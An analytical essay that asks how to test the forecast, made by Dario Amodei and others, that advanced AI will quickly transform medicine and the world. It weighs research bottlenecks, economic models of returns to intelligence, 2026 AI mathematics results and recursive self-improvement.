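# Will advanced AI quickly make the world much better? How to judge the claim

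## What the optimistic forecast says and how to make it testable

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence expect advanced AI to make the world much better within about a decade of its arrival. They talk of cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and much longer lives. Others expect the same technology to take decades to do much good, or to benefit mostly people who are already rich. The two camps often argue about different things. If one person predicts that AI will cure cancer by 2036, meaning that laboratories will have found treatments that work, and another calls this impossible, meaning that people will still be dying of cancer then, both could be right.

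### Three kinds of advanced AI

The meaning of the forecast depends heavily on how "advanced AI" is defined. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy popularised the term in 2016. Because the term is defined by effects, nobody can tell that an AI is transformative until the world has changed, and a forecast that transformative AI will change the world is nearly true by definition. *Superintelligence*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised with his 2014 book of that name, is AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task.

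*Powerful AI* is a term of Dario Amodei's. He is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, listed six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It has every channel that a person working remotely has, from text and video to mouse, keyboard and internet, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
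- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and does them alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, which take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world may hold them back.
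- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition lists the AI's abilities but not its effects, so an observer could in principle tell that powerful AI had arrived before any of its benefits appeared. A single copy could meet the definition without being superintelligent, though millions of fast copies working together might amount to superintelligence.

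People expected rapid benefits from advanced AI long before any system could have met these definitions. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He popularised the name "Singularity" for what would follow, but was far from sure that humans would benefit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was sure they would, wrote in a 2005 book that the Singularity would come in 2045 and that technology developed before then would defeat disease and ageing. Amodei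 shares some of Kurzweil's hopes for medicine, but he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because even a very intelligent system would need time to run experiments and build hardware.

### What Amodei forecast in 2024 and in 2026

In 2024, Amodei forecast that powerful AI would let biologists and doctors make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The forecast rests on his guess that many more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries at least ten times as fast as now. He was describing a world in which "everything goes right", and he warned that he had not used a rigorous method to draw up his list of expected achievements and that its details would almost certainly be wrong.

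On 10 November 2026 Anthropic began marketing its shares to the public with a roadshow video, the customary pitch to investors before a company's first listing. In the video, Amodei predicted that mental illness, heart disease, Alzheimer's disease and cancer "will be relics of the past" in "less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). He also said that "if we do this right" humanity could create an age of miracles. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timeline impossible.

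The wording had been changing for some months. In August, Amodei wrote that AI could make most human diseases curable in the next five to ten years, a period already counted from the present, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reports that he gave the same range on 23 September, after Anthropic had reported that Claude had found what may be a new gene-editing mechanism. Sina's Chinese report of the September statement, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), adds a condition. AI would have to enter every stage of biomedical research and development, and even then Amodei said only that the goal might come true. By November "could" had become "will", though Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei, were more careful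 in their letter to the same investors, where Constantin found the phrase "potentially curing".

Amodei had money at stake. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, put his net worth at $15.5 billion in August, when Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reported that the biotech executive Rami Elghandour thought the pitch reeked "of desperation". In 2024, Amodei had written that he seldom talked about the benefits of AI partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist, and that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul. His financial interest makes his confidence weak evidence, but it does not make the forecast false, and he had made most of this forecast two years before the share sale. The forecast should therefore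 be judged on its arguments.

### Five questions

A forecast of this kind becomes testable once its author has answered five questions.

1. What starts the clock?
2. What is to be achieved?
3. For whom?
4. By when?
5. On what conditions?

The forecast's deadline depends on when the counting starts. In the 2024 essay, it starts when powerful AI exists, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In early 2026, he repeated the definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, and wrote that it might be one to two years away or considerably further off. In the roadshow passage, he counted from "today". The table shows the resulting deadlines.

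| Powerful AI first exists at the end of | Window in the 2024 essay | Years from powerful AI to the roadshow deadline (November 2036) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2031 to 2036 | about 10 |
| 2028 | 2033 to 2038 | about 8 |
| 2032 | 2037 to 2042 | about 4 |

If powerful AI arrives immediately, the two statements have practically the same deadline. Amodei may now think it is here or nearly here, which would reconcile them. If it arrives in 2032, the roadshow deadline will pass before the essay's window opens. Delay is a real possibility, partly because Amodei himself has asked for it. "We need to slow down," he said in a September interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Each year of delay would push the essay's window back by a year but leave the roadshow deadline unchanged.

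People may also disagree about whether the essay's forecast period has started. Speed and the number of copies are easy to measure, but "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" is not, and two careful judges could date that milestone years apart. Someone who wants to hold the 2024 forecast to account needs a test or panel agreed in advance.

The essay's headline claim is hard to check because it is measured against a century of unaided human progress that nobody will ever observe. Its separate aims are more useful. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out how much they differ from the roadshow's single promise that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would become "relics of the past", which drops all the essay's reservations. For cancer, Amodei thought cuts of 95 percent or more in both deaths and new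 cases were possible, with some rare and difficult cancers left over. He expected Alzheimer's to be prevented, but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He put heart disease under "improved treatment", in a catch-all group with diabetes and obesity. He guessed that most mental illness could probably be cured, though conditions that lie in the structure of the brain would be harder.

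The cancer figure also requires more than a century of ordinary progress in a decade. Amodei starts from a fall in cancer death rates of about 2 percent a year. If that continued, the rate after *n* years would be 0.98ⁿ of its present level, which is 36 percent after fifty years and 13 percent after a hundred. A 95 percent cut would take about 148 years. To achieve it in ten, the death rate would have to fall by about 26 percent every year. This does not refute his forecast, since cures can come in jumps.

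The word "cured" can also describe at least four situations: a laboratory has a treatment that works, a regulator has approved it, patients can get it wherever they live, or the disease has gone. Amodei wrote in 2024 that developing a cure is different from eradicating a disease. In the same essay, he hoped that when his friends' children grew up, disease would sound to them the way "scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague" sounds now. This comparison is close to "relics of the past" and just as loose, because smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories, while plague still infects people every year and doctors treat it with antibiotics. The timeline for cancer differs by decades depending on whether it is supposed to become like smallpox or like plague.

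Amodei's essay and the roadshow passage differ on who benefits. In the 2024 essay he guessed that "maybe 50%" of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in five to ten years. He gave the discoveries the same five to ten years, so invention, approval and delivery on that scale would all have to happen within that period. He did not expect poor countries to catch up fully by then, but proposed the goal that they should at least be healthier than rich countries are today. In the roadshow passage he named no group of people. Taken literally, a disease that is a relic is a relic for everybody, which is a far stronger claim than the essay's. Investors may well have understood him to mean something weaker.

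The roadshow statement sets a clearer deadline. If what it predicts hasn't happened in "less than a decade", it will be possible to say that Amodei was wrong. Other leaders of AI companies have been less specific. In clips that open the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both speak of what AI may do for disease "one day", which sets no deadline. Some of the aims in the 2024 essay have a deadline but would be hard to check when it arrives. Amodei expected human lifespan to double to about 150 years, but conceded in a footnote that people might have achieved this within the ten years and not yet know.

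Conditions are the most treacherous of the five. "If everything goes right" and "if we do this right" are both fair warnings, but an author can use either to excuse any failure, because a failure is itself a sign that something did not go right. A condition is of use only if an observer can check it without looking at the result. "Regulators allow shorter trials for drugs with large effects" passes that test, and so does "no government halts the training of larger models". Conditions also lower the probability of the bare claim. Let *p* be the chance that they hold in time, *q* the chance of the promised result if they do, and *r* the chance of that result if they do not. Then:

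chance of the result = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Suppose a reader gives the conditions a 50 percent chance of being met, and gives the result a 60 percent chance if they are met and a 2 percent chance (*r*) if they aren't. The overall chance of the result is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 31 percent. The reader can therefore agree with the essay's conditional forecast and still think the roadshow's forecast is probably wrong.

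A testable version of the roadshow claim about cancer might be that by 10 November 2036, the worldwide age-adjusted death rate from cancer will be at least 95 percent below its 2026 level. A testable version of the 2024 claim might be that within ten years of the day a named panel finds all six properties in one AI system, regulators in at least one large country will have approved treatments that can prevent or cure most cancers, provided that no war or AI disaster has stopped medical research. Amodei might reject both wordings, but the exercise would still be useful because he would then have to supply his own.

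### Rapid is one claim and extremely good is another

All of this concerns whether benefits come quickly, which is a separate question from whether they add up to an extremely good world. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. If treatments for most cancers arrived in 2033 but only rich countries could pay for them, while governments used the same AI to watch their citizens, the forecast of speed would be right, but few people would call the result extremely good. If everything in the 2024 essay came true in 2080, the outcome would be wonderful, but the forecast would have failed, and most people who are now middle-aged would not live to see it.

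Amodei is much more confident about rapid progress in medicine than about his other predictions. He was less confident that AI could bring growth to poor countries, and called annual growth of 20 percent there a "dream scenario" that would not happen by default. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would help peace and democracy in the way he expects it to help health, and he worried that it would make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. So a new drug that AI discovers in record time would support his views on biology, but it would be almost no evidence that the world as a whole will turn out well.

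Several things have to happen for an AI that can do research to lead to an extremely good world. AI has to speed up the research. Companies and doctors have to turn the findings into products and test them, and then hospitals, firms and households have to adopt what works. The gains have to become large enough to raise growth across the economy, and poor people have to get a real share of them. Governments have to cope with the change without blocking it or abusing it, and people have to spend the new wealth on things that make lives better. Throughout, no person or AI can cause a catastrophe that undoes the rest. A forecast of an extremely good world within ten years depends on all of these steps, and on most of them happening fast, while a forecast that new cancer drugs will exist depends only on the research, the tests and the absence of catastrophe.

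## How to estimate how much AI speeds up research

Amodei's medical forecast rests mostly on faster research. He proposed asking about the *returns to intelligence*, meaning how much faster or better people get a task done when they can apply more or better thinking and all else stays the same. Economists similarly ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine if nothing else changed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. In research, better thinking may help people find a proof sooner, but it does not make bacteria divide faster.

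### What more thinking cannot speed up

Amodei named five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve.

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments can take months, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. *Serial time* is the time that such steps take, one after another, however clever the people in charge are.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might not do much better.
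- Some systems are too complex to predict. When three stars orbit one another, small measurement errors usually grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days.
- People set limits through laws, habits and politics. Drug developers must run clinical trials, for example, and Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
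- Physical laws set limits too. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information always takes some energy.

Physical laws are the only absolute limits on how fast research can go. Over time, intelligence can find ways around many of the others, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test, or by helping to build a bigger particle accelerator. Returns to intelligence may therefore be low in the first year of powerful AI and much higher in the tenth, so it is harder to forecast progress over one decade than to forecast what is eventually possible.

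### Amodei's case for tenfold faster discovery

Amodei guesses that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He expects these major discoveries to come ten times as fast with AI, for several reasons. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them in parallel. He adds that successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money.

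Even if tools drive half of progress, an AI that makes that half ten times as fast won't necessarily make progress as a whole ten times as fast. If the other half stays the same and the two add up, progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times as fast. If each half needs the other, it is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times as fast. A tenfold gain requires nearly everything else to follow from the tools, as Amodei believes it does.

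Past tools suggest that greatly improving one part of research may speed up the whole much less. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that microscopes and telescopes improved on human eyesight almost without limit, yet progress in the fields that use them didn't accelerate dramatically. He sees the same pattern in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which transformed one step of drug design without speeding up the whole process very much. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the AI researcher Kording and the economist Marinescu (2025) cite evidence that medical research has yielded less and less progress per researcher since at least the 1980s, a period in which DNA sequencing became vastly cheaper. Amodei could reply that each tool removes one obstacle,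 and that ten new tools a year might do what one a year could not, but nobody has tried this.

Repeated success is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a scientist with one great discovery also attracts more money and better students, which make the next discovery more likely. The skill involved also may not be intelligence. Kording and Marinescu describe the psychologist Lewis Terman's long study of children with IQs above 140, who did reasonably well in life but were not all outstanding. Terman's team had tested two future Nobel Prize winners and turned them away because their scores were too low. If great experimenters succeed more through persistence or a feel for the laboratory than through intelligence, better reasoning alone may not reproduce their success.

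CRISPR is Amodei's best example of a late discovery. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA it comes from, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Some of that delay came from a lack of data, because until the 2000s researchers had too few viral genomes to notice that parts of this DNA matched viruses. A brilliant AI in 1990 would have lacked the same data. But there is good reason to think that researchers also overlook connections. In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) described a "burden of knowledge", meaning that as science grows, each scientist can master a smaller share of it. He cited a study of papers and patents which found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact they have, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. An AI that has read the literature of every field has less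 reason to stay in one, which is probably the best support for Amodei's case.

Working in parallel is plausible too, within limits. The inventors of mRNA vaccines did not have to wait for CRISPR, but CRISPR's inventors needed sequencing first. Parallel teams may also find the same thing. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP≠VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which formulas are hard to compute. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The second proof may contain new ideas, but the two efforts settled only one conjecture.

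### How waiting limits a single project

However fast AI thinks, a project cannot finish before its unavoidable waiting is over. Let *s* be the share of a project's time that more thinking cannot shorten, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the steps AI can't speed up limit how much faster a whole project can go. In a ten-year project, researchers might spend three years waiting for cells to grow, animals to age and equipment to arrive, which makes *s*, the share of time AI can't shorten, 0.3. If AI does everything else a hundred times faster, the other seven years shrink to 26 days. The waiting still takes three years, so the project runs only 3.3 times faster.

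| Share of time that is waiting (*s*) | Speed-up if *k* = 10 | Speed-up if *k* = 100 | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A tenfold gain with *k* at 100 requires *s* below about 0.09, or less than eleven months of waiting in the ten-year project. That may be possible, because *s* can change. Amodei expects AI to design better experiments and learn more from each round, so fewer rounds are needed. If this cut the waiting from three years to one, the same project would run 9.3 times faster. Once AI thinks fast enough, reducing the number of experiments speeds up the project far more than thinking even faster between them.

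The formula limits how much AI can speed up one project, but not how many projects can run at once. An institute that always has ten ten-year projects under way completes about one a year. If AI lets it run a hundred at once, and each takes 3.07 years, it completes about 33 a year. Output grows 33-fold, although each project is only about 3.3 times faster. Amodei has something like this in mind when he says he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Every project has a minimum delay, and running more projects at once doesn't shorten it.

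This is a good reply, but a hundred projects need ten times the benches, animals and technicians that ten projects need. AI can supply the thinking for all of them at little cost, but somebody still has to build and staff the laboratories. Running more projects at once also helps less when discoveries build on one another. At ten years per project, a century has room for a chain of ten discoveries, each depending on the last, while a decade at 3.07 years per project has room for a chain of three. A "compressed 21st century" could therefore match the real one in the number of discoveries and still lack those that come at the end of long chains.

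### Jones's model of AI in research

Jones quotes Amodei's question about returns to intelligence and answers it with an equation. Let *Z* be whatever the research should improve, such as survival with a particular cancer. The rate of progress is:

d*Z*/d*t* = ζ *Z*^φ [∫ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

Here *r*(*j*) is the amount of work people or machines get done on task *j*, and the integral runs over all the tasks in the field. φ sets whether progress gets easier or harder as the field advances, and ζ is a constant. The result depends mostly on θ, which sets how badly one slow task holds back the others. When θ is −1, the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, an average dominated by the low values.

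Suppose a field has two equally important tasks, both done at speed 1, and AI makes one of them infinitely fast. The ordinary average of the two speeds is now infinite, but the harmonic mean is only 2. The task still done at speed 1 is a *weak link*, a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits the result. Jones said in his talk that bottlenecks like this prevent infinite gains.

In his main example, θ is −1, a third of research spending goes to machines of all kinds, and humans do half of the tasks. The laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it where it does the most good. The table shows the resulting limits.

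| What becomes infinitely productive | Progress per dollar rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines already do | 1.44 |
| All of the tasks that machines already do | 2.25 |
| All of those and 25% of present human tasks | 4 |
| All of those and about 53% of present human tasks | 10 |
| All of those and 90% of present human tasks | 225 |

The formula for the last three rows is 1/[ρ(1 − *x*)]², where ρ is the share of current human tasks that humans keep and *x* is the machines' share of spending. With ρ at 0.1 and *x* at one third, the result is 225. The denominator is squared because the remaining human tasks affect the result in two ways. There are fewer of them, and the laboratory can now spend its whole budget on them.

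The speedup therefore depends much more on how many research tasks AI can take over than on how well it does them. If AI takes over 80 percent of human research tasks, machines about ten times as productive as now are enough for a tenfold gain in research productivity. At 60 percent, they must be about a hundred times as productive, and below roughly half, no increase in their productivity is enough. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not make research ten times as productive if more than half of what human researchers do cannot be done on a computer.

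There are two reasons for caution about these figures. First, Jones assumes that more money buys more progress on the leftover tasks. More money can speed up pipetting if the laboratory can hire technicians, but it can't make a mouse age faster. If the leftover tasks consist of waiting, the 225 might describe the output of a whole field, but hardly the speed of a single project. Second, the evidence for θ is indirect. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about −1, but they compared teams with different members, not laboratories with different machines.

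Researchers could replace much of the argument about ρ with measurement if they had a list of cancer research tasks like the one in PaperBench. PaperBench, a test for AI models, splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded one by one.

### Kording and Marinescu's ceiling

Kording and Marinescu start from the idea that intelligence only helps people make better use of physical things. They describe output *Y* as a combination of a physical input *P* and an intelligence input *I*:

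*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The model was built for the whole economy, but it also fits a laboratory, where *P* is experiments and *I* is thinking. The number τ is the weight of the physical input. The exponent ρ, which is unrelated to Jones's ρ, determines the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ). This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. When the elasticity is below one, both inputs are essential.

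Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity at 0.6 and τ at 0.2. If both inputs start at 1 and the physical input stays there, ten times as much intelligence gives 4.4 times the output. A hundred times as much gives 8.7, a thousand times gives 10.5, and no amount gives more than 11.2.

An elasticity below one implies a ceiling, but the estimate of its height is close to a guess. Nobody has measured how well intelligence substitutes for physical inputs, so Kording and Marinescu used the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They chose the value of τ for illustration. The ceiling drops to 4.8 when τ is 0.35, the highest value they tried, and rises to 32 when τ is 0.1, the lowest. If the elasticity is above one, there is no ceiling. The ceiling also holds only for a fixed physical input, so doubling the laboratories would double it.

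Kording and Marinescu point out that the number of researchers keeps growing while each contributes less, which they take as evidence that returns to intelligence are already falling. This could mean that science has nearly all the intelligence it can use. It could equally mean that the remaining problems are harder and that progress has continued only because the number of researchers has grown. In that case, a huge new supply of researchers is just what science lacks.

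### Does intelligence have an upper bound?

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine intelligence, has suggested that intelligence may have a limit. The economist Noah Smith quotes and answers him in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet regards intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that it measures how well a mind turns information into results, and that this ratio has a maximum. On this view, getting smarter is like making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Chollet grants that smart people are not quite at that limit, and that machines have faster processing and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

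Some events are too random for anyone to predict well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think trained humans are already close to the limit of how well events can be predicted in many fields. They expect, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections.

Even if Chollet is right about a limit on how clever each researcher can be, this does little to weaken Amodei's forecast. Amodei's argument requires many more researchers as good as the best humans, and Chollet's limit does not restrict their number. Smith makes the same reply, arguing that nobody knows how to raise the number of brilliant people quickly, but companies can build more data centres.

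He gives two further reasons. The first is that AI could gather practical knowledge that no single person holds. For example, the German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines using many small tricks spread among its employees, none of whom could write down the whole method. The second is that AI might exploit patterns too complicated for people to grasp or explain to one another. Linguists tried for decades to capture language in simple rules, and AI models learned to write fluently without them. If other parts of nature are like language, a group of people with good tools could not match an AI, because they could share only what they could put into words. But one success with language is weak evidence that the same is true of plasma or cells.

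Chollet may also be right that there is a bound but wrong about how close people are to it. In mathematics, the results of 2026 suggest that people were not close.

### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Mathematicians need no laboratory, and computers can check their proofs, so *s* is close to zero and a very large speed-up is possible. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the disproof the first historically significant proof by an AI model, though human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

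Exactly six months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Problems, which a mathematics foundation selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the summer of 2026. AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and helped solve Riemann in November. Expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another would be solved by the end of the year.

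AI can also work on many problems at once. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. About 3,600 problems remained, so a *k* that counts only the successes would be far too high.

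One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that in November an AI also proved a conjecture about quantum computing that he and a colleague had posed in 2009.

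We cannot tell how much time AI saved from the age of the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. They are still working through it. If it is correct, AI brought that theorem forward by very little. The pace across the whole field is better evidence of a speed-up than any one famous case.

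Human understanding may be a new bottleneck in mathematics. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that, the day after OpenAI's release, people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz told him that the Unique Games proof read like the work of someone "on psychedelics". This need not slow down an AI that builds on other AIs' theorems, because it can rely on a checked result without finding it beautiful or clear. But mathematicians value a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for the new ideas it might contain, and it will take them months to find out what those are. Williams also raises the possibility that this kind of skill does not transfer far beyond mathematics and programming.

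There is less evidence from biology. The possible gene-editing mechanism that Anthropic reported in September is an unusual, CRISPR-like pattern in the DNA of viruses. About 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. This looks like a small example of Amodei's argument, in that the data already existed, the connection had gone unnoticed, and many copies were searching at once.

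But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Claude's finding was essentially the same as one in his team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, though he suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Even if Claude found the pattern independently, a human team seems to have found it first, so the case is poor evidence that AI makes discoveries years before people would.

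In early October nobody knew what the new system does, and biologists have to test it in the laboratory to find out. Suppose a human team would have needed one year for the search and two years for the laboratory work. Cutting the search to 21 hours would make the whole project only 1.5 times as fast. Now suppose AI also planned the experiments and ran them through robots, doing everything except the waiting a hundred times faster. If waiting took up 10 to 30 percent of the original time, the project would run between 3.3 and 9.2 times as fast. For biology as a whole to speed up tenfold, AI would then have to reduce the number of experiments, or somebody would have to pay for many more laboratories.

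## How to judge whether AI that improves AI removes the limits

An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people still has to wait for cells to grow. Some optimists reply that such an AI could also do AI research and so would soon improve. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. These optimists argue that if each round goes faster than the last, AI will soon be capable enough to find ways around slow experiments, scarce laboratories and whatever else holds researchers back today. Forecasts of progress based on today's bottlenecks would then be far too low.

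AI that improves AI removes the limits only if advances in AI lead to further advances and the resulting AI also removes limits outside AI research. Neither condition implies the other. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter definition, which covers only an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. The company wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

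### A century in a decade

The research group Forethought has made the boldest well-known estimate of what AI could do for research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They count scientific and other intellectual advances as progress, as well as new machines. To convey the pace, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. People would walk on the Moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

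*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares two growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of thinking AI models do grows more than twentyfold a year, according to Forethought's newsletter post on the paper. By a rough calculation, if human effort kept growing at 5 percent, people would do about 2,600 times as much research over the next century as they now do in a year. To do that much in ten years, AI would have to supply an average of about 260 times today's human effort. An AI workforce that started out doing as much research as humans do now and grew twentyfold a year would pass that level in its second year.

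The estimate does not depend on recursive self-improvement. According to the LessWrong announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it holds even if AI never speeds up its own development, computing power stops growing soon and efficiency gains slow down. But it counts only thinking. In Kording and Marinescu's main example, unlimited intelligence with a fixed number of experiments raises output at most 11.2-fold. Ten years at that rate would equal 112 years of research at today's pace. Human researchers would take about 39 years to do that much if their effort grew 5 percent a year, so fitting it into ten would still be extraordinary.

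MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the speed-up to be uneven, greatest in fields like mathematics and computer science and smaller in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. So even if they are right about the average, medicine may get less than a century's worth of progress.

### Does each doubling come sooner than the last?

Whether self-improvement accelerates or fizzles out depends on a number that researchers call *r*. It is the number of times AI research capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Let *C* be the amount of research that AI can do in a month on a fixed stock of computers, and *E* all the research effort so far. Then:

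*C* is proportional to *E*^*r*

For *C* to double, *E* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI supplies all the effort, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series adds up to about 41 months (12/(1 − 0.707)). If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the second takes 24 months and the third 48.

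| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 21 years | no limit |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 8.2 years | 23 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Mathematically, *r* = 1 is the line between an explosion and no explosion. A ten-year forecast hardly changes if *r* is 1.07 rather than 1, but it changes a great deal if *r* is 2.

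Nothing would actually become infinite in month 41. With *r* at 2, the tenth doubling would take 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours, but developers need weeks or months to train a large model. Some improvements also run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that already gets 50 percent of the possible work out of its chips, so its efficiency can double only once more. As such limits are reached, *r* would fall and doublings would take longer again. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect friction to slow such growth into an S-shaped curve, but they don't know when. The timing matters a great deal, because five doublings would make AI research capacity 32 times as large and twenty would make it about a million times as large.

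### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

The formula treats research capacity as one quantity, so enough weak AIs can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

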